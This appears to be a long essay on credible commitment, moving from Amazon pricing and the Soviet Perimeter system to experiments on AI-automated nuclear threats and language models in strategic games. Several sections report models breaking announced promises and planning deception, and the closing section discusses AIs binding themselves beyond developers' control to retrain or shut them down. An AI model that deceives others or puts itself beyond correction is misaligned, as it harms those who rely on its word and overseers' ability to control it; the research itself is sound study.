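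A seller who faces this rule is in much the same position as Brown and MacKay's rival, except that the penalty is lost sales instead of a lower competing price. A discount on another site brings that penalty quickly, so the seller may do better to raise the price there. If the FTC is right about the dates, the rule has lasted for more than a decade, so sellers have good reason to expect it to continue. But Amazon can still change it, so the credibility of its commitment depends on its record.

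Amazon also decides which pricing tools sellers on its marketplace may use, and it competes with some of those sellers. In Brown and MacKay's model, a platform that cared only about profits from its own products would give itself the fastest software and the firmest commitment, while one that valued its customers' gains at least as much as profits would allow neither advantage.

Fortune (2024) reported that Judge John Chun let the FTC's case against Amazon proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims. In March 2025 he rejected New Jersey and Pennsylvania's attempt to revive their state-law claims over Amazon's price-raising project. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* reports that he found nothing "unconscionable" about the project and nothing deceptive about Amazon's concealment of it.

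The FTC's case has not gone to trial. Chun had scheduled it for October 2026, but MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) reports that he moved it to March 29, 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides have since argued over whether to keep that date, because a California judge called a related trial's January start unrealistic. As of November 30, 2026, Rhodes still gave March 29 as the date. Chun will decide the case without a jury. The final replies on which claims and expert evidence he should hear are due on December 23.

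## Automated nuclear retaliation

A government that carries out a nuclear threat may lose its cities, while a firm that punishes a rival's discount loses some profit at worst. The government's enemies therefore have good reason to doubt its threat. Suppose a country threatens to answer any nuclear attack with its whole arsenal, and an enemy fires one nuclear weapon at a remote military base. If the country retaliated in full, the enemy would fire its remaining missiles at the country's cities. The country's leaders would do better to hold back, and an enemy who foresees this can ignore the threat. A threat to answer an all-out attack is easier to believe, because the victim would have little left to lose. But even then retaliation would gain the victim nothing, and its leaders might be dead or unable to send orders.

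The Soviet Union threatened to respond with full force to any use of nuclear weapons. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, raised this threat with Vitalii Kataev and Viktor Popov, who had both worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee. They readily agreed that its purpose was to deter the Americans. He then asked what the leadership would have done after two or three strikes on remote bases in Siberia. After a long pause, Kataev said, "I just don't know." The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when officers asked him to push a button, and wanted to know if it was definitely an exercise.

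Nuclear threats in support of an invasion are even harder to believe, because the country making them could withdraw instead. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites research by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence.

### Certain destruction or a small risk of it

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined that for $10 billion the United States could bury a device able to destroy all human life and connect it to a computer and a network of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Nobody would have to decide to retaliate, so an enemy could not hope that the Americans would change their minds.

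Kahn meant this doomsday machine as a thought experiment, and he rejected it. He wanted a deterrent to be controllable as well as frightening and inexorable, and nobody could control this one after the fifth bomb. If deterrence failed anyway, the machine would kill everyone before anyone could reconsider.

The machine could also go off by mistake. Suppose ordinary retaliation leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear attack each year, and the machine would remove that risk. It is then worth having only if its chance of misfiring is below one in a thousand each year. The real limit is much stricter, because an ordinary nuclear war would leave survivors.

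Schelling's remedy, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose nuclear war may still choose to do something that makes one slightly more likely, such as putting its missiles on high alert. The enemy then only has to believe that events could get out of hand, not that the government would start a war on purpose. The driver in Chicken who commits to a one-in-ten chance of going straight makes a threat of this kind.

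Let *G* be what a country loses by conceding and *L* what it loses in a nuclear war. It does better to concede when standing firm carries a risk of war above *G*/*L*. If a disputed territory is worth 1% of *L* to one side and 3% to the other, the first side should concede once the risk passes 1%, while the second can stand firm until it reaches 3%. The side with more at stake can therefore win without binding itself to anything. But standing firm still risks war, and fifty crises that each carry a 1% risk have a 39% chance of leading to at least one war.

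Schwartz and Horowitz list several ways to raise the risk, including putting forces on high alert, making public threats that stake a leader's reputation, and giving lower-level officers the authority to launch. In each case, a person still has to decide to fire, barring a mechanical failure. A computer could remove that decision, because it has no stake in the outcome unless somebody programs one in.

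### How Perimeter worked

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a system also known as Dead Hand, which partly resembled Kahn's machine. The best-known description comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build it and talked at length to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) and an interview with Thompson on KPBS (2009) describe the steps in its operation.

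Perimeter was normally dormant, and a senior official had to switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it tested its communication links to the military leadership. If any link still worked, somebody was presumably alive to give orders, and the system shut down. If every link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a junior officer in a protected bunker.

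The officer could then fire command missiles from heavily protected silos. These missiles carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), they would broadcast coded launch orders to any surviving weapons as they flew over the country.

In this version a person makes the last decision, but other insiders disagreed about that step. Hines interviewed Kataev and Andrian Danilevich, and *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) also includes interviews with Varfolomei Korobushin and Viktor Surikov.

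| Witness | Former position | Account of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Yarynich | Colonel in the missile forces | An officer in the bunker decides |
| Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | Sensors launch the command missiles and nobody pushes a button |
| Kataev | Central Committee adviser | Leaders either launch the command missiles themselves or release them to automatic triggers |
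| Danilevich | General Staff strategist | Planners considered an automatic system but rejected it, because it could start a war by accident |
| Surikov | Missile engineer | He designed the automatic trigger, but the military never adopted it |

Kataev was sure that the system was working by the early 1980s. Surikov said that his superiors had approved the trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Yet nine months before Surikov gave this account, Korobushin had told Hines that the system existed. He had brought it up to show that an American directive on nuclear targeting would have been futile, so he had a motive to make retaliation sound certain.

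In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal paper that a proposal for a fully automatic retaliatory system, which leaders would have activated in a crisis, had not received adequate attention. He was well placed to know whether such a system was already in service, and he would hardly have written this if it was. Most likely, the command missiles were real and engineers designed an automatic trigger for them, but the Soviet Union had not deployed it by 1985.

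Belyakov also wanted the Soviet Union to activate his system "with a notification to the adversary", because he understood that a commitment can deter only an adversary who knows about it. The military, however, kept Perimeter secret.

### What a secret system was good for

The Soviet military kept Perimeter secret even from the Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when the system went into service, knew nothing of it either. Because the Americans were unaware of Perimeter, it could not have deterred them from attacking, although it could have retaliated if they did.

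The United States kept an airborne command post flying throughout the Cold War, which served much the same purpose as Perimeter, and made sure that Moscow knew. The Soviet Union could have announced Perimeter, but Thompson gave KPBS three reasons why it did not: the Soviets were secretive by habit, the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick a system they knew about, and Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves.

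A leader who receives a warning of incoming missiles has perhaps ten minutes to decide. The warning may be false, and Danilevich mentioned flocks of geese as one cause. But a leader who waits to be sure may be dead, or cut off from the missiles, before giving the order. Fear of losing the chance to retaliate therefore gives the leader a reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

Let *r* be the probability that the warning is real, and *d* the probability that waiting through a real attack would leave the country unable to retaliate. Suppose the leader thinks failing to retaliate would be as bad as starting a war by mistake. Launching at once is then better if *rd* > 1 − *r*, or equivalently if *r* > 1/(1 + *d*). If waiting would certainly disarm the country, the leader launches on any warning that is more likely true than false. If Perimeter cuts *d* to 10%, the leader launches only when at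 least 91% sure that the warning is real.

Only the Soviet leaders had to know about Perimeter for this to work, so secrecy did no harm, and it protected the system from sabotage. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's article as reporting that Yarynich and another Russian source, Alexander Zheleznyakov, explained the system this way. Zheleznyakov said it was meant to cool down "hotheads". The explanation fits a design that a leader could switch on and then leave alone. But it is also the most flattering explanation Yarynich could give for a system he built, and he gave it decades later. According to Thompson in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Yarynich also praised Perimeter for relieving politicians and the military of "unique responsibility". In Yarynich's own account, that responsibility went to a junior officer in a bunker who would have known very little about what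 was happening outside.

Perimeter could also lower *d* only to a limited extent, because it protected the launch order but not the weapons. Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander of Russia's missile forces, said in an interview that the system still worked and that Russia had improved it, but that little would be left to launch by the time it acted (Warrior Maven, *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*). Danilevich put more trust in mobile missiles and submarines, which are hard to destroy in a first strike. Soviet planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. A country with such a reserve can wait before launching, whether or not it has a system like Perimeter.

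Now that the system is public, Russian politicians can use it in threats. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand during a quarrel with Donald Trump, who replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev's remark was incomplete as a commitment because he did not say that anyone had switched the system on, or what the United States could do or avoid doing to stay safe.

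### Testing automated threats

No state has ever used an announced automatic system to get its way, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments. Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

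In one version of the story, Putin would make the final decision himself. In the other, he has announced that artificial intelligence will launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

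In the first experiment, in September 2023, members of the British public each read one version or the other, chosen at random. The second, in February 2024, left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, which made the two versions more alike. In October 2024 a third experiment used this milder wording with British Members of Parliament. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so each read both versions, in random order.

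| | Public, first sample | Public, second sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO acts** | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| **Support for NATO acting anyway** | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| **Perceived chance of an accidental launch** | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

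Automating the threat made it more believable to the public, as the theory of commitment predicts, but had a weaker effect on whether people wanted to defy Putin. In the first sample, the share who strongly opposed defying him rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated, while between 42% and 47% supported defying him whether or not it was automated.

A country's incentive to concede depends on how much riskier it is to defy the threat than to obey it. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived risk of Russia using a nuclear weapon by about 12 points if NATO defied the threat. It also raised the perceived risk of Russia using one by mistake, even if NATO stayed out, by about 13 points. On these answers, obeying reduced the risk by no more than it did without automation.

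Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may still push a target to back down. That makes sense if conceding ends the crisis and Russia switches the system off. Schelling's threat depends on the same condition, because a risk that continues after the other side concedes gives it no reason to concede. An automated threat would therefore need a believable promise to switch the system off, and the survey did not mention one.

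The MPs' responses are harder to explain, because they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a new technology that nobody can reason with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something unprecedented.

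Uncertainty can explain the result only if the MPs also disliked not knowing the odds, as many people do. Someone who simply weighs the damage by its probability makes the same choice at 39% whether the figure is firm or a guess. The second explanation requires no difference in beliefs, and if it is right, automation works by giving the target's leaders an excuse. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. MPs who saw both versions side by side may also have felt that the automated one called for a different answer, although they would probably then have rated it as more credible too.

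All three experiments remove the hardest part of the commitment by telling people that the system is on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the same researchers, Schwartz and Horowitz, consider how a state could prove that. It would not reveal the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. An enemy would also have reason to doubt the state's claim, since leaders dislike giving up control and, if automated threats work, a state can gain by bluffing. A public announcement would put the leader's reputation at stake, and spies might confirm that the system is real. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a modest probability that it is real could make a target hesitate. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

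They call the effects of 9 to 13 points meaningful but modest. For the country making the threat, I think it matters more how many people were still prepared to defy it. When defiance could lead to nuclear war, commitment is worthwhile only if the other side almost always yields. A survey answer is not the probability that a government would act, but with more than 40% of the public in favour of acting, I find it hard to believe that the real chance of defiance would be small enough.

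### When the alarm is false

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that this was a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior figures in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its exercises that autumn as cover for a first strike, which made a false alarm more dangerous.

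In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alert that reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, the crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. Yeltsin opened the case and looked at the information but gave no order to launch, according to an interview published by PBS.

Petrov was right to be suspicious, because attacks are much rarer than errors. If a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack comes once in a thousand years, then 99% of its alarms are false. A machine that fired at every alarm would start a war after ten years on average. Switching it on only in a crisis greatly reduces this risk. At the same rate, the chance of a false alarm during a two-week crisis is about 0.4%, though it may well be higher when both sides have their forces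 on alert.

Petrov's false alarm, which was caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds, would not have set off Perimeter, even with the automatic trigger Surikov described. Perimeter's sensors detected the light, shock and radiation of actual explosions, which clouds do not produce. According to Yarynich, the links to the leadership also had to be dead. An earthquake could still falsely meet both conditions by shaking the ground and cutting cables. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered only that the system was not on.

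The machine in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario would have fired in response to Petrov's alarm if it had attributed the missiles to NATO. It has to act on early warning because its purpose is to stop NATO from intervening with conventional weapons. A system that only retaliates for a nuclear attack can wait for proof of one, but a system that enforces a lesser demand must respond to more ambiguous events, such as aircraft taking off, so it is much more likely to make a mistake. Using automation offensively is therefore more dangerous than using it only to retaliate, even if no one defies the threat.

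Keeping a person in the loop does not fully solve the problem, because people tend to trust computers too much, and the next officer in Petrov's position may accept what the screen shows. Schwartz and Horowitz also point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of share value within minutes, faster than people could step in, though the market later recovered. They add that hackers could set off an automated system to start a war between two of their enemies.

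The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own dead hand, because stealthy and hypersonic missiles leave too little time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz instead recommend that nuclear states make their weapons harder to destroy, which reduces the temptation to automate.

The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and the United States and China have an informal understanding not to automate the decision to launch. Russia has made no such pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz would like more of the nuclear powers to make a binding agreement and write it into their own laws, but they admit that inspectors could probably never verify it. A state can't easily prove to its enemies whether a computer or a person controls its missiles.

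## Language models that announce what they will do

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people how they would respond if a machine controlled an enemy's missiles. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put language models in charge of both sides. That experiment and several later ones bear on whether a model can convince an opponent that it will do what it says, and whether it gives way to an opponent who seems committed.

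### A nuclear crisis with public signals and private actions

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both came from the same 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

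Both sides acted at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the following turn, along with the other's action. A model could therefore use signals only to build a record of keeping its word or to make threats about later turns. It couldn't show that it was committed before the other side chose, as a driver in a game of chicken does by visibly throwing out the steering wheel while the other driver can still swerve.

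Actions matched signals about 70% of the time overall. The rate was 75% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Claude matched its signal in 84% of its milder actions, but it exceeded its signal in 70% of its actions between a nuclear demonstration and a limited nuclear strike. Payne interprets this as Claude deliberately building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later. However, he grouped the turns by how extreme the action was, and extreme actions are bound to exceed the signal more often than mild ones. An opponent needs to know how often an extreme action follows a mild signal instead.

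Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held its position or escalated after the other 208. Opponents de-escalated less often after a tactical nuclear strike, 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another. He concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance, although the 208 cases include opponents who only held their position. Judging whether threats helped at all would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

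GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out. Claude made only 34 and followed through more reliably, but its threats led to de-escalation 29% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2, a difference of less than one case in 34 threats. Claude's greater reliability seems to have brought hardly any extra compliance.

The rules of the simulation may explain much of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that backed down therefore lost territory at once, and a nuclear strike could win outright, so these models had less reason to give way than a driver in Chicken has. The scenarios also included warnings that a side that looked weak would lose allies or even its regime.

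### Restraint that rivals could count on

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. In these games GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and then exercised it, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. Payne describes this as credibility for passivity. Like a driverless car that always stops, GPT-5.2 convinced its opponents that it would yield.

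The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on the second-to-last turn. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a recent nuclear threat, took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking", and forecast nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and under the rules the threat was enough to win the game.

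Gemini made a similar mistake in a 20-turn game. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini cited such gaps between signals and actions when it forecast another conventional move on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead signalled and chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, but Gemini could not see that signal until the turn was over. One of the random accidents built into the simulation turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

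Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. A simpler explanation is that it followed one rule throughout and escalated only when it was otherwise certain to lose. Its rivals had seen only the restraint this rule produced early in the game. They also knew about the deadline, and could have worked out that restraint would be worth much less to GPT-5.2 near the end.

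Twenty-one games are too few to settle this, and GPT-5.2's losing record without deadlines comes from only four of them. The deadlines also came with different stories. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, so the deadline may not have been the only cause of the change. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Much larger samples raise the question of whether models have stable dispositions at all. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country the model advised and some of the wording, and asked each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the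 options each time, which may explain some of the variation.

Random answers can still amount to a commitment if their odds stay fixed, as they do in a random police patrol schedule, but the models' odds changed with the details of the question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when they advised North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the prompt included a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. These differences may be reasonable as advice, but a rival who has measured a model's odds in one crisis can't rely on them in the next.

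### Promises that nothing enforces

Payne's signals arrived too late to affect the opponent's current move. In other experiments, players receive each other's announcements before they act. Economists call such messages cheap talk when they have no direct effect on payoffs and don't commit anyone to an action.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games for three to five players. They told each model which moves it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, ranging from 29.4% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 72.9% of opportunities to break their word when this harmed nobody, compared with 38.4% when they would profit at the group's expense. A second model read the written reasoning behind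 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the nine models, the majority of these explanations showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking its word.

The 56.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often models break promises in practice, because the researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them. They tested every possible combination, including some that no sensible player would announce, and told each model to maximise its payout. A player with that goal should ignore a non-binding announcement, just as the row player in the Up/Down game would announce Down and then play Up.

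A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of each game. In each round, a model first wrote a private plan, then read the announcements of the players before it, made its own, and chose its move once everyone had announced. It then saw everyone's actual moves and rated how much it trusted each of the other players.

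How often each model broke its announcements depended on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of them in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3% in one where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already described the deception in their private plans more than 90% of the time.

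The researchers tested how different models play together by placing one Llama among four copies of another model in the restaurant game. The five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap dish is worth $5 and costs $2. Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to their share, so they come out $3.80 ahead whatever the others order. But if everyone orders it, each ends up with $2, instead of the $3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap dish.

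| The four other diners | Llama's average when it announced first | The others' average | Llama's average when it announced last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 |

If the other four always order the expensive dish, Llama gets 2 when it also orders it and −1.80 when it orders the cheap one. The averages then imply that Llama, when announcing first, ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% of rounds with Claude.

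Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models interpreted announcements. Llama acted as if the others' announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. Llama did worse when it spoke last and had heard more announcements, which fits this explanation. But credulity alone can't explain the gap, because a selfish diner who believed every announcement would still order the expensive dish. Llama also seems to have reciprocated what looked like cooperation. And in all-Llama groups, players almost always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so Llama doesn't consistently treat announcements as binding, whether its own or other players'.

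This was close to a contest between fixed players and one that could adapt. The majority ordered the expensive dish almost regardless of what Llama said, and Llama saw their orders after every round. It could have stopped losing money by ordering the expensive dish too, but the gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The fixed players gained because their opponent failed to adapt, unlike a Stackelberg leader, who relies on the follower adapting well. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, where one player's cooperation benefits the others less.

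When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a table, their announcements became reliable. In the first round, both models usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. They came to believe each other, and their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But the announcements now described only what each would have ordered anyway, and everyone's payoff stayed at 2.

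A message can also change the behaviour of the model that sends it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played four kinds of game for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Messages reduced how often players switched moves between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, and players settled more often on the cooperative move. Most of the drop came from two of the four models, which had alternated between the two moves in almost every round without messages. Steadier play makes a model easier to predict, which a commitment requires, but nothing in these games stopped a model from changing its plan.

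### Contracts that exist only in the prompt

A binding contract should solve the problem, because a model that signed one could not break its word. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this. The benchmark contains 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each structured as a simple two-player game such as Chicken or the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of the same model play against each other, and the score is the share of games in which they reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. In a test on six models, the researchers added text to the stories saying that the players could, for instance, exchange messages, sign a binding contract or follow a mediator's advice.

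The mediator, which privately recommends a move to each player, raised the score by 31 percentage points from 62%, while contracts raised it by only three points. In Chicken, however, the two copies crashed in 6% of games without any added text, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models often went straight after reading that the other side would swerve.

Going straight is the best response to a driver who is committed to swerving, but when both drivers reason this way, they crash. A binding contract to swerve would have made these crashes impossible, since neither driver could have gone straight. The contracts in the benchmark were only sentences in a prompt, and each model could still choose either move. The result is therefore weak evidence about binding contracts between AI systems, but it suggests that models respond to the other side's commitment when they can exploit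 it.

There is less evidence that language models yield when yielding is their best response. Payne's models mostly stood firm against threats. The small reasoning models that faced extortionate programs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma mostly ended up near mutual defection, although cooperating would have raised their scores. But neither experiment gave a model proof that its opponent could not change course. A direct test would be to tell one model playing Chicken that the other driver has no steering wheel, make sure that this is true, and measure how often the first model swerves.

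### The first price on the table

Models seem to give way more easily in bargaining, even to an offer that binds nobody. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The copies bargained over the price and nine other terms, such as the delivery date and the warranty, and each had its own private priorities. In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or the seller cared about the price.

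Schelling's house buyer had to make a bet with a third party before the seller would accept that $16,000 was his limit. If these models settle near whatever number comes first, a negotiator could get much of the same benefit by naming a low price first. However, the researchers did not set the opening prices, so something else could have influenced both the opening price and the final price. They repeated their main experiments with a second model, DeepSeek-R1, but the finding about opening prices comes from Qwen alone.

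Knowing the other side's priorities did not help the models bargain harder or give them an adaptive player's usual advantage. When the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer wanted, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is as bad as no deal and 1 is ideal. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it mostly used them to accommodate the buyer without getting anything in return.

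The instructions probably made both sides more compliant. They described any deal better than walking away as worth having, and by their definition almost every permitted contract qualified. From turn 31, they required the model to accept any such offer. A model that follows these instructions should therefore accept a greedy offer that its opponent has repeated for 30 turns. But both sides had the same instructions in the experiment, so neither faced an opponent that refused to change its offer.

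### Why a record of past moves is not enough

GPT-5.2's long record of restraint misled its rivals in the nuclear simulation. Suppose a rival gives an 80% chance to the rule "always hold back" and a 20% chance to the rule "hold back until defeat is near, then strike". Both rules produce the same moves until the deadline approaches, so under Bayes' rule the chances stay at 80% and 20% however many turns of restraint the rival observes before then. In the reputation models, by contrast, every choice of Down was evidence of commitment.

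Threats have the same weakness, since a model's readiness to retaliate stays hidden until somebody attacks it. Payne found that deterrence rarely worked, and when it did, the model had already shown that it would act. In his simulation, this often meant using nuclear weapons, which is far too destructive a way for a real state to prove that its threats are serious.

Even if a model's behaviour were perfectly stable, its opponent would need to know that it will still be facing the same model. The developers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests. Whoever runs a model can also give it new instructions between conversations. A stable disposition therefore becomes a commitment only if the opponent can verify which model it faces, what instructions that model has, and that nobody can change either before the model acts. The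 opponent can't learn any of this from the model's announcements, though programs that can read each other's code might be able to check some of it directly.

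## AI systems that could bind themselves

A language model's announcements and past moves can't prove what it will do next, but its code might be better evidence. An opponent can read a program before dealing with it, which nobody can do with a person's intentions. An AI could also hand a decision to a much simpler program, such as one that rejects every offer below 60%, and leave itself no way to interfere. Because software can be copied exactly, two parties can run the same program, and each knows that the other's copy follows the same rule.

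An AI might also find it easier to make a commitment in the first place. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, points out that people can't make a lifelong commitment on a whim, whereas an AI could just change its code.

### Proving which program is running

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that other agents can't interpret these weights. An opponent with a full copy of them could test the AI in many situations, but could not tell from the weights what it would do in every situation. The AI can avoid this problem by writing its commitment as a short, readable program and giving that program final control over its actions.

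The opponent then has to know that this is the program running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a tool for this called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't read or alter. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the code it is running, and the opponent compares this with the fingerprint of the code it has read. On one recent type of Nvidia chip, the protection reduces performance by at most 7%, so a whole language model could run inside one.

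Researchers have broken into such environments by, for example, measuring how long operations take. Even a secure environment protects only what happens inside it, so the owner could still run a second program on another machine or cut the power.

| Obstacle | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read a network's weights | Technical | A short program with the final say |
| The code on show may not be the code running | Technical | A signed fingerprint from sealed hardware |
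| Attackers can break the seal | Technical | Better hardware |
| The owner has another way to act | Control | Letting the program itself hold whatever is at stake |
| The developer can retrain, replace or switch off the AI | Control | Giving up that power in a way others can check |

Better engineering could remove the technical obstacles, but the others will remain as long as somebody wants to keep control. Commitments are easiest to make binding when they involve money. If both parties deposit it in a smart contract, a program on a network that neither of them runs, they can't get it back by unplugging a computer. A car or a weapon is harder to bind because it usually has an owner who can still reach it and shut it off.

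The proof doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an AI playing Chicken has shown its opponent a program that always goes straight. Let *h* be the opponent's estimate of the probability that the AI's owner has a hidden override and would use it to avoid a crash. If the opponent goes straight, it gets 3 if the owner would override the program and −10 from a crash otherwise, for an average of 13*h* − 10. It gets 1 by swerving, so it should swerve unless *h* is above 11/13, or about 85%.

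However, the owner does best by bluffing while keeping a secret override, which avoids a crash if the opponent doesn't yield. Opponents can work this out, so they have good reason to suspect an override unless something rules it out. Developers also have a better reason to keep control, since they may need to stop a system that misbehaves. The more reliably people can correct an AI or shut it down, the less its own promises bind it.

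### Programs that read each other

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, committing to a move doesn't help the leader, but committing to a program can. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. One such program, which we can call Match, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The results below use the payoffs from the repeated game.

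| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Match** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

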